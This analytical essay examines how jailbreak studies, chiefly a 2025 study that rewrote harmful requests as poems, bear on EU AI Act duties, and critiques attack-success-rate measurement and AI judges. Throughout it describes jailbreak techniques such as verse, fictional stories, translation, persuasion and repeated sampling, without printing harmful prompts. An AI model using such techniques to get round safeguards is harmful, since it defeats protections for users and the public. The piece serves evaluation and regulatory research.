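# How single red-teaming studies should feed into regulatory conformity assessment of general-purpose AI

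## Jailbreak studies and what compliance means for general-purpose AI

In a red-teaming study, researchers try to make an AI model misbehave and report how often they succeed. Many of these studies concern jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards and get an answer it should refuse to give. New studies appear all the time, and some researchers also conclude that the models they jailbroke fall short of what regulation requires.

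In the European Union, that is a claim about the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act puts duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Whether a single paper can show a breach depends partly on what its authors measured and partly on what the duties are. The duties cause confusion because conformity assessment, the best-known compliance procedure in EU product law, does not apply to these models.

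### What a jailbreak study measures

Large models learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone do serious harm. Developers use safeguards to keep such material from users. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, guardrails that check prompts while the model runs, filters that classify content, limits on use, and systems for detecting abuse. Legislators wrote the list with sexual imagery in mind, but developers use the same tools against requests for weapons or malicious software.

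Some of these measures, such as refusal training, change how the model itself responds. Others, such as filters, are separate programs that check the prompt or the answer and can block either. A researcher who uses a model through a programming interface may therefore face fewer measures than a customer who uses the company's own app, and an attack that works through the interface may fail in the app.

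The term red-teaming comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI companies red-team their own models before release. Outside academics usually do it after release, and most of their papers share one design. The researchers collect a set of harmful requests, often from a public benchmark, and ideally confirm that the models refuse the plain versions. They then apply an attack, a systematic way of changing each request, such as rewording it, setting it in a fictional story, spreading it over several turns of conversation, or having another program search for a version that works. They send the altered requests to one or more target models. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. Because there can be thousands of responses, researchers often use an AI model as the judge and have people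 check a sample. The main result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested requests for which the judge decides the attack worked.

The researchers choose each of those parts. One set of requests may cover only serious crimes, while another also includes mild insults. A lenient judge will count a jailbreak as successful when the model stopped refusing but wrote nothing a criminal could use. The percentage alone doesn't show these choices. Regulators need to know them because the legal duties concern risk, and a failed refusal is at most one factor in risk.

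### Conformity assessment and high-risk systems

Before selling a toy or medical device in the EU, a manufacturer must show that the product meets essential requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. Legislators set these requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. After the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the law scholar Martin Ebers traces the AI Act to this tradition, in which regulators and industry share the work of making general duties concrete.

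The AI Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, as the process of demonstrating whether such a system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 43*). These requirements cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery.

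How conformity is assessed depends on the kind of system. For some systems, the provider must use a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to carry out assessments.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
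| Other listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider, through internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names | 2 August 2028 |

Conformity assessment involves outside scrutiny less often than one would expect from the name. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, assesses its own system and documents the result without a notified body.

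The dates in the table were set recently. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. As of December 2026, no high-risk system has to meet the AI Act requirements that a conformity assessment checks.

Once they apply, a provider will have to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification of the system. A new jailbreak does not modify the system, so even for a high-risk system, a published attack would not by itself trigger a new assessment under that rule. It might well expose a failure to meet the robustness or cybersecurity requirements, however.

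### What the law asks of general-purpose models

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. If a company sells a CV-sorting tool built on a language model licensed from another firm, the tool is a high-risk system and the company must assess its conformity. The firm that supplies the model does not need a conformity assessment or a CE mark for it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) sets out questions for determining whether a company must conduct an assessment, and supplying a general-purpose model does not by itself require one.

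That supplier instead has the duties listed in Chapter V of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* for model providers, Article 53 requires it to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate others. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks,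 report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The duty to evaluate includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", or red-teaming. Providers must therefore do much of what jailbreak researchers do themselves, and keep a record of it. But Article 55 sets no attack success rate (ASR) above which a model fails, and it does not require a model to withstand every attack. The tests are meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a high ASR does not by itself establish a breach of Article 55.

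Legislators came closer to a test of that kind in 2026, for one narrow class of harm. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards, if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The European Parliament and Council added in recital 12 that foreseeable ways around the safeguards count in judging whether they are adequate. A jailbreak study could matter here, but one success would not settle the question, because the outcome has to be reproducible and the safeguards have to be inadequate. The rule applies to AI systems, and Article 55 has no counterpart to it.

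The rules for general-purpose AI models apply well before those for high-risk systems. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a paper that tests an older model may concern a provider that is not yet required to comply.

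People sometimes use "conformity assessment" more loosely, to mean a judgement by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, about whether a model's provider meets its duties under Chapter V. The 2026 amendment makes the two senses easier to confuse because it gave the AI Office responsibility for the pre-market assessment of some high-risk systems where Article 43 requires a third party, including certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Notified bodies carry out these assessments on the Commission's behalf, but they still assess the system rather than the model.

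### The Code of Practice and the presumption of conformity

Articles 53 and 55 are short and general, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to help providers understand what would satisfy them. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with industry, civil society and others, and signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

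Commentators often put the Code's legal effect more strongly. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers signatories a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A few months earlier, Ebers had cited the second sentence of Article 55(2) to make a similar claim about the draft, but only if the Commission adopted the Code by an implementing act, a binding measure on how to apply a law.

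That sentence concerns harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The first sentence of Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The second grants a presumption of conformity to providers that meet harmonised standards, but only as far as those standards cover the duties in question. Under the third, a provider that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The *Article 40* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu fits this reading. It extends the presumption to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, but providers earn it by conforming to harmonised standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal, not by following codes of practice.

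The text of Article 55(2) already contradicted what CSET and Ebers wrote in 2025, and the 2026 amendment weakens their position further. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, so the condition in Ebers's argument can no longer be met. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes its view.

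Codes and standards are easy to confuse because they appear in the same paragraph of the Act and seem to offer similar practical benefits. The Commission promises signatories of the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Following a standard, however, can give a provider a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards says shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. A provider with that presumption could answer a jailbreak paper by pointing to the standard it had followed, and the regulator would have to disprove conformity. A signatory's adherence to the Code also counts in its favour, but the AI Office can weigh the new evidence alongside it without first having to overcome a presumption. Even so, a published jailbreak is not proof of a breach, for signatories or for anyone else.

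A harmonised standard for general-purpose models is not close either. As of May 2026, the standards in preparation dealt with high-risk systems, and the news service MLex reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models …* that the Commission was holding back technical standards for models to test the Code first. For now, the Code is the most detailed official account of compliance with Article 55 and the natural place to start when asking whether a new attack reveals a failure.

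### Who might act on a paper

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and their providers. The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. External evaluators are testers from outside the company. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes how signatories commit to giving enough of these evaluators free access to their models, in some cases to versions with minimal safeguards. Academic researchers choose their own questions, often work with the access any customer can buy, and write mainly for other researchers.

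These people face very different consequences if a paper turns out to be wrong. A provider that reruns an attack and finds nothing has lost some staff time. If the AI Office restricted or fined a provider because of a result that later proved wrong, it would have harmed a company without cause and weakened its own case the next time. Waiting for certainty is also harmful when the attack is real and millions of people use the model. So what should a single paper change, and for whom?

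## The 2025 poetry study and what it claimed about regulation

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models from nine providers and reported that they got harmful answers from leading models by rewriting requests in verse. They also drew conclusions about how companies show compliance with EU law, which makes the study a good case to follow in detail. The paper came out on 20 November 2025, and the same day a trade publication reported that the models might be in breach of the AI Act.

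The researchers belong to Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DexAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. In December 2025 a Portuguese follow-up, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), listed their paper as a preprint without peer review. The third and latest version of the original paper dates from 16 January 2026, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have followed.

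### How the researchers tested the models

The researchers first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each poem sets a short scene in metaphor and ends with one explicit instruction that a model should refuse. The poems cover four systemic risks named in the Code of Practice: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control (where people can no longer reliably direct an AI model or shut it down), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers kept the poems private and published only a harmless stand-in about baking a cake.

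The twenty hand-written poems were a small set, and the people who wrote them wanted them to work. To test whether the effect was more general, the researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the consortium MLCommons, with 100 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories such as hate, privacy and violent crime. They had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, turn every prompt into verse, with a fixed instruction to keep the original request and not make it more harmful. They also gave it five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. They discarded the new poems in which the rewriting had changed the type of harm, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

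The researchers sent each prompt to each model once, through the standard programming interface and with the provider's default safety settings. They did not follow up or adapt the wording to a particular model. A real attacker could try again after a refusal, so this was a fairly mild test. The benchmark prompts alone, in prose and in verse, produced about 60,000 responses.

Three AI models served as judges: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Each labelled every response safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. People inspected the responses on which the judges disagreed. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 responses. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between these people and the judges but give no figure. A response counted as unsafe if it contained instructions or technical details that would help someone do harm, or if the model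 simply went along with a harmful request.

### Results

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 62% on the hand-written poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe response to all 20, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to none. On the benchmark prompts, the average ASR rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse.

Results differed widely between providers, which the overall averages don't show. The table's figures for hand-written poems are averages over each provider's models, calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

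| Provider | Models tested | ASR, hand-written poems | ASR, benchmark prompts in prose | ASR, benchmark prompts in verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 92% | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 87% | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 3 | 88% | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2 | 80% | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 75% | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 2 | 70% | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 2 | 40% | 11.9% | 35.0% |
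| OpenAI | 5 | 26% | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 30% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Converting prompts to verse raised the rate of unsafe responses by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by three for Anthropic's. All the models did worse on the hand-written poems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave an unsafe response to 45% of them but to fewer than 10% of the converted prompts. There were only 20 hand-written poems, so one response changes a model's score by five percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

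The 62% is also hard to interpret because the researchers report no results for the same 20 requests in plain prose. Some models might have answered some of those too. The benchmark prompts are better evidence of the effect of rewriting, since every model received both the original and rewritten versions.

On those prompts, the ASR rose in all 12 hazard categories, by 25 points for sexual content and 45 for privacy. For indiscriminate weapons, the category closest to the risks that worry regulators most, the ASR rose from 6.81% to 45.13%. Among the hand-written poems, the ones about code injection and password cracking had the highest ASR, at 84%. The two about enriching uranium had ASRs of 56% and 40%, and one about psychological abuse had an ASR of 24%.

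MLCommons had already tried its own jailbreaks on AILuminate, and they roughly doubled the attack success rate, from 20.11% to 39.93%. Bisconti and colleagues argue that verse is the stronger attack because it increased the rate fivefold. But both attacks reached almost the same rate, and verse had the larger relative increase mostly because it started from a lower baseline. MLCommons also used different judging methods, and Bisconti and colleagues themselves say that the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

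### From a gap in testing to a breach of EU law

In their conclusion, the researchers see a "significant gap in current evaluation and conformity-assessment practices". Static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, are useful evidence of compliance only if a model responds similarly when users reword a request. Putting requests into verse changed the results a great deal, so benchmarks alone may overstate how robust a model is in real use. The researchers propose that frameworks relying on single scores add stress tests that vary the style of the prompts or put them into stories.

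This is a criticism of one type of evidence. The researchers do not identify a provider that relied on benchmarks alone or a duty that a provider breached. They can only be using "conformity assessment" in the loose sense. Article 55 already requires adversarial testing, so a provider that ran only plainly worded benchmark prompts would fall short of it with or without this paper.

The claim became much stronger in the trade press. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in MLex, in *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*, that models had explained how to build nuclear and biological weapons "in violation of EU rules". According to the article, the researchers had shown that leading companies' safety features did not meet the standards of the Act or the Code. The January 2026 version of the paper contains no such finding. The same laboratory came close to one in April 2026,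 when Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* that likely no provider performed well enough to guarantee compliance with EU robustness requirements.

Bertuzzi also gave the success rate of the hand-written poems as roughly 90%. Their average was 62%, and DeepSeek was the only provider whose models averaged above 90%. The article did say that the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026.

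Most other coverage omitted EU law and focused on the danger. WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) opened by claiming that a poem could get ChatGPT to help build a nuclear bomb. The researchers had not tested the ChatGPT app, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, gave unsafe responses to two of the 20 poems. The paper does not identify those two. WIRED also reported that the method worked on all 25 models to some degree, but it did not work on at least one of them.

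The Commission and six of the providers gave Bertuzzi no immediate comment. *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (Farrant, 2025, Euronews) reported that the researchers had warned every company before publication and offered the full dataset, and that only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study. Meta declined to comment, according to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025). Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, gave the fullest answer, describing a "multi-layered" approach to safety and saying the company was updating its filters to "look past the artistic nature of content".

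### Problems with the evidence

Bisconti and colleagues write that the effect "holds uniformly" across the models, but their own tables contradict this. When the prompts were in verse, the attack success rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 unsafe responses in 1,200 to about seven. GPT-5 nano's rate rose from 0.82% to 1.47%, a difference of about eight responses. Because the method hardly affects some models, it is not a "universal" jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word.

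They also argue that smaller models consistently refuse more often than larger ones from the same provider, and Bertuzzi passed this on as a sign that the most capable models are the most vulnerable. If true, this would matter for the AI Act, because its duties on systemic risk fall on the most capable models. The pattern does appear in the GPT-5 family, where the ASR on the hand-written poems rose from 0% for the smallest model to 5% and then 10% for the largest, a difference of two poems. But it reverses in OpenAI's open models, where the smaller gpt-oss-20b had an ASR of 23% on the converted prompts, against 9% for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's smaller model also did worse than its larger one on these prompts.

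The researchers make an error in their regulatory argument, where they write that verse can cut refusal rates "by an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. On the benchmark prompts, the average share of safe responses fell from about 92% to 57%. The biggest drop for any model was from 91% to 23%, a factor of about four. The attack success rate did rise more than tenfold for some models, which can happen when the starting rate is very low. Qwen3-Max, for example, went from 2.93% to 55.44%. This is still a serious failure, but a regulator who took the sentence literally would think that models had almost stopped refusing.

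All three judge models were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems. A model might score its own answers too leniently, or fail to detect the harm in a poem for the same reason that it answered the poem when tested. Either would make the reported rates too low. DeepSeek-R1 might also have written poems that worked particularly well on DeepSeek's models, which would exaggerate how badly those models did. That can't fully explain their results, because DeepSeek's models also had the highest average ASR on the poems that people wrote, and a Mistral model had the highest ASR of all on the converted ones.

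People checked only 600 responses, about 1% of the total, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 5%. The introduction also still has the word "placeholder" where the names of two of the judges should be. The researchers acknowledge that AI judges tend to label too many responses unsafe, yet they consider their own rates a likely lower bound because they labelled conservatively. That is hard to accept when going along with a request was enough to count as unsafe. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the prompts and responses, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, thought the researchers should have released their data.

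The study also cannot show that verse itself made the safeguards fail. The researchers did not have DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the prompts in any other way, such as in differently worded prose, so any unusual rewriting might have had a similar effect. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, told DW in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that they did not yet know whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor contributed most. The cause matters less to a regulator than to a scientist, since the safeguards failed either way, but it matters to a provider that has to decide what to fix.

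Companies object that a model's refusals are only one of their defences. In The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said of the safety layers around Claude that "Bypassing one doesn’t bypass the others." Bisconti and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study the separate filters or other layers that companies add around a model, and they allow that such layers could reduce the effect or make it worse.

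That may be right, but the spokesperson offered no test results for it, and the argument does not apply equally to every provider. The models from DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot AI are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the company's filters. However, someone who has downloaded a model has little need to use a poem to get past its refusals, because, as The Star reports, tools can now remove a model's trained refusals with very little effort.

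### Benchmark hazards and the Code's systemic risks

To connect their results to EU rules, the researchers matched the 12 AILuminate hazard categories to the four systemic risks in the Code. The match is loose. They put privacy, intellectual property, non-violent crime and violent crime under cyber offence. Harmful manipulation covers seven categories, including hate, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and child sexual exploitation.

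In the Code, cyber offence refers to enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. Harmful manipulation refers to strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Many of these harms are terrible, but they don't fit either definition. A model that explains how to commit an assault has failed badly, but its answer does not help anyone attack a power grid. AILuminate's categories cover what a chatbot might say to an individual user, and a model can do poorly on most of them without posing a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

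Only one category, indiscriminate weapons, clearly matches a systemic risk, though it also covers explosives as well as CBRN weapons. It contains 100 of the 1,200 prompts. Loss of control has no category of its own, and the researchers found only a "partial" match with privacy and a "weak" one with intellectual property. Galisai and colleagues dropped loss of control when they matched the same benchmark to the Code in 2026. The evidence that verse works for loss of control therefore comes from a few hand-written poems, three according to the paper's description of its method and four according to its results.

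The hand-written poems fit the Code better because the researchers wrote them with its risks in mind. They are still requests for information, and the judges did not assess whether the answers were correct or would have helped a malicious person more than a search engine could. The fit is also uneven, since the poem about psychological abuse falls under harmful manipulation even though it concerns harm to one person.

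The researchers also do not establish which of the 25 models carry systemic risk, so it is unclear how many fall under Article 55. Several are small, including a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Another Mistral model dates from November 2024, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. According to Bertuzzi's list of signatories, four of the nine providers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Meta) had not signed the Code's safety commitments, so failing to meet the Code's expectations would not by itself put them in breach of the Act.

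### What the results still support

The main result stands despite these problems. The ASR on the benchmark prompts rose for 24 of the 25 models, and by more than 50 percentage points for ten of them. The same judges scored the prose and the verse, so a general tendency to label too much as unsafe would have raised both figures. Judging errors could explain a jump of that size only if they occurred mainly on the responses to poems. That is possible but not the most likely explanation, and a larger human sample would help to rule it out.

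The best support for the researchers' regulatory point comes from comparing models that had similar scores on prose prompts. Qwen3-Max gave unsafe responses to 2.93% of the plain prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.06%, so the two models seemed about equally safe. When the same requests were put in verse, the rates were 55.44% and 9.69%. Bisconti and colleagues are therefore right that a low attack success rate on plainly worded requests is weak evidence of robustness on its own, since it is a poor guide to how a model will respond to the same requests in another form.

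MLCommons had found something similar with its own jailbreaks, so the case for testing reworded requests does not depend on this one paper or on poetry. DexAI evaluates AI systems and stands to gain if regulators ask for more tests, which is a reason to check the measurements but not to dismiss them. For a model with systemic risk, the AI Office could reasonably ask the provider whether its adversarial testing included changes of style, and what happened when its other safeguards were switched on. The paper is grounds for asking, especially about the models that did worst, but it doesn't contain the answers.

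## What an attack success rate shows and does not show

Bisconti and colleagues sent each prompt to each model once. Other researchers send the same request dozens or hundreds of times and count it as a success if any attempt works. Both groups call the result an attack success rate, so a regulator who sees only the percentage cannot tell which procedure produced it.

A definition that covers both is the share of requests for which the judge marks at least one of K attempts as successful:

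ASR = (requests with at least one judged success in K attempts) / (all requests tested)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the rate is the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved at least once. If researchers make 100 attempts at each of 50 requests and succeed exactly once per request, the ASR is 100% even though only 1% of attempts worked.

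An attack success rate may count answers to requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research reviewed a published set of 160 prompts that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack, but some did not seem harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, yet the original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models.

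What counts as an attempt is also unclear. A language model's output is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Some researchers count every new response as an attempt, while others run an automated search through hundreds of trial prompts and report only the response to the final one, as a single attempt.

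### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack has the same probability p of working on a request each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and about 98% in 400, although the attack itself has not improved.

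The formula holds for one request at a time. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 90 attempts at each request would succeed on about 42% of them, well below the 60% that the formula gives for a 1% rate. Converting a published one-attempt rate into a 90-attempt rate therefore requires the results for each request.

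Researchers have compared ASRs measured at very different values of K. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the inventors of an attack reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. They had taken one response per request for the older attack and 392 for their own, and a program had picked the most promising of the 392. With that many responses, a 1% chance of success per attempt would give an ASR of 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% under almost all the model settings the inventors had varied, so most of the apparent gain came from making more attempts.

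They also sent the 160 prompts mentioned above to Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, 50 times each at a high temperature and without a jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge. Both figures include some answers to harmless questions.

Repeated attempts are still a fair test because someone who wants a dangerous answer can ask again, and a one-attempt rate understates their chance of eventually getting one. How often they can ask depends partly on the provider. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of AI judges, left out commercial models partly because sending harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Regulators should treat K, the number of attempts, as an assumption about the attacker, and ask for it when a paper doesn't state it.

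### One set of attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight known attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. An AI judge, Qwen3-30B, uses written criteria to rate whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

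The table shows four of the eight attacks, with averages over the three models calculated from the results for each model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
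| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under keyword matching, with 144 successes in 150 cases, and the least successful under the AI judge, with four. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contained no refusal, so keyword matching counted them as successes. The AI judge was less strict than the classifier on the fictional story, finding 56 successes where the classifier found none.

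The researchers then reversed a ranking by changing how the attacks ran. On Vicuna, one of the three models, repeated rewording had an ASR of 64% and the fictional story 32%. These rates came from one response per request for the story and five searches of up to five rounds each for rewording. With five responses per request, the story's ASR rose to 66%, and with a single five-round search, rewording's fell to 16%. Because the researchers changed both the number of attempts and the structure of the search, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

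They also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unaltered, 100 times each, at the default temperature of Ollama, a popular tool for running models. With one attempt per request, the ASR had been zero under all three judges. With 100 attempts, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the AI judge. One of the researchers read the responses and, using an informal standard, put the ASR at about 42%. Many of the apparent successes were incoherent, but 42% is still high for a model that had refused every request when asked once. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, whether the test is run by the provider or by its critics.

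All three models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and two date from 2023. They are very different from the models that fall under the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the full experiment only once, did not check their AI judge against independent human labels, and used the same Qwen model to help construct two of the attacks. They do not claim statistical significance. The study is good evidence that the choice of procedure can determine which attack looks best, but the size of the effect may differ considerably on larger models.

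### How far to trust the judge

The weakness of keyword matching was already known. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried an attack that had reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time and got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They built a set of 313 requests and a judge that gives refusals a score of zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. The AI judge in the study by Nguyen and colleagues uses the same criteria.

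To test their StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 responses and converted the labels to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching scored the responses 0.48 higher than the people did, StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 lower. Moderation tools look for harmful content, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that a dangerous answer may use neutral language and an abusive response may not answer the request.

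But a later study, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which drew on 6,642 human labels, found that four AI judges did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest once the researchers corrected for responses that the judge had wrongly flagged as harmful. That attack generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to select responses that the judge has misjudged.

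Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The poetry study's majority vote could fail in the same way, although its judges were newer and much larger than the four in the audit.

The audit was a harsh test because people labelled only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, and any judge would look better if they were included. But a reported success rate counts flagged responses as successes, and people considered many of them harmless.

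### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Researchers who know how often a judge errs can correct for it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The observed success rate contains both:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

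true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, using error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above.

If a study observes an attack success rate of 10%, and its judge has a false positive rate of 8% and a true positive rate of 90%, the true success rate is (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 2.4%. Among 1,000 responses, about 24 are harmful, and the judge correctly flags 22 of them. It also flags 78 of the 976 harmless ones, so nearly four in five reported successes are false positives.

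The same judge distorts higher rates far less. An observed 62% would be corrected to 66%, because the harmful responses the judge misses outnumber the harmless ones it flags. If the poetry study's judges had these error rates, which is purely an assumption, correcting for them would change its averages from 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse to 0.1% and 42.8%. The gap would grow from 35 percentage points to 43, but the ratio would go from about five to more than 400. A claim that an attack multiplies the success rate by some factor can therefore depend almost entirely on a few misjudged responses in the baseline.

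The correction requires accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. With an observed rate of 10% and a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 5% gives a true rate of 5.9%, while an FPR of 10% gives zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes how small errors in these estimates produce huge changes in the corrected rate when the judge barely separates harmful responses from harmless ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. The near-random judges in the audit would have this problem, and no formula can make results that depend on them reliable.

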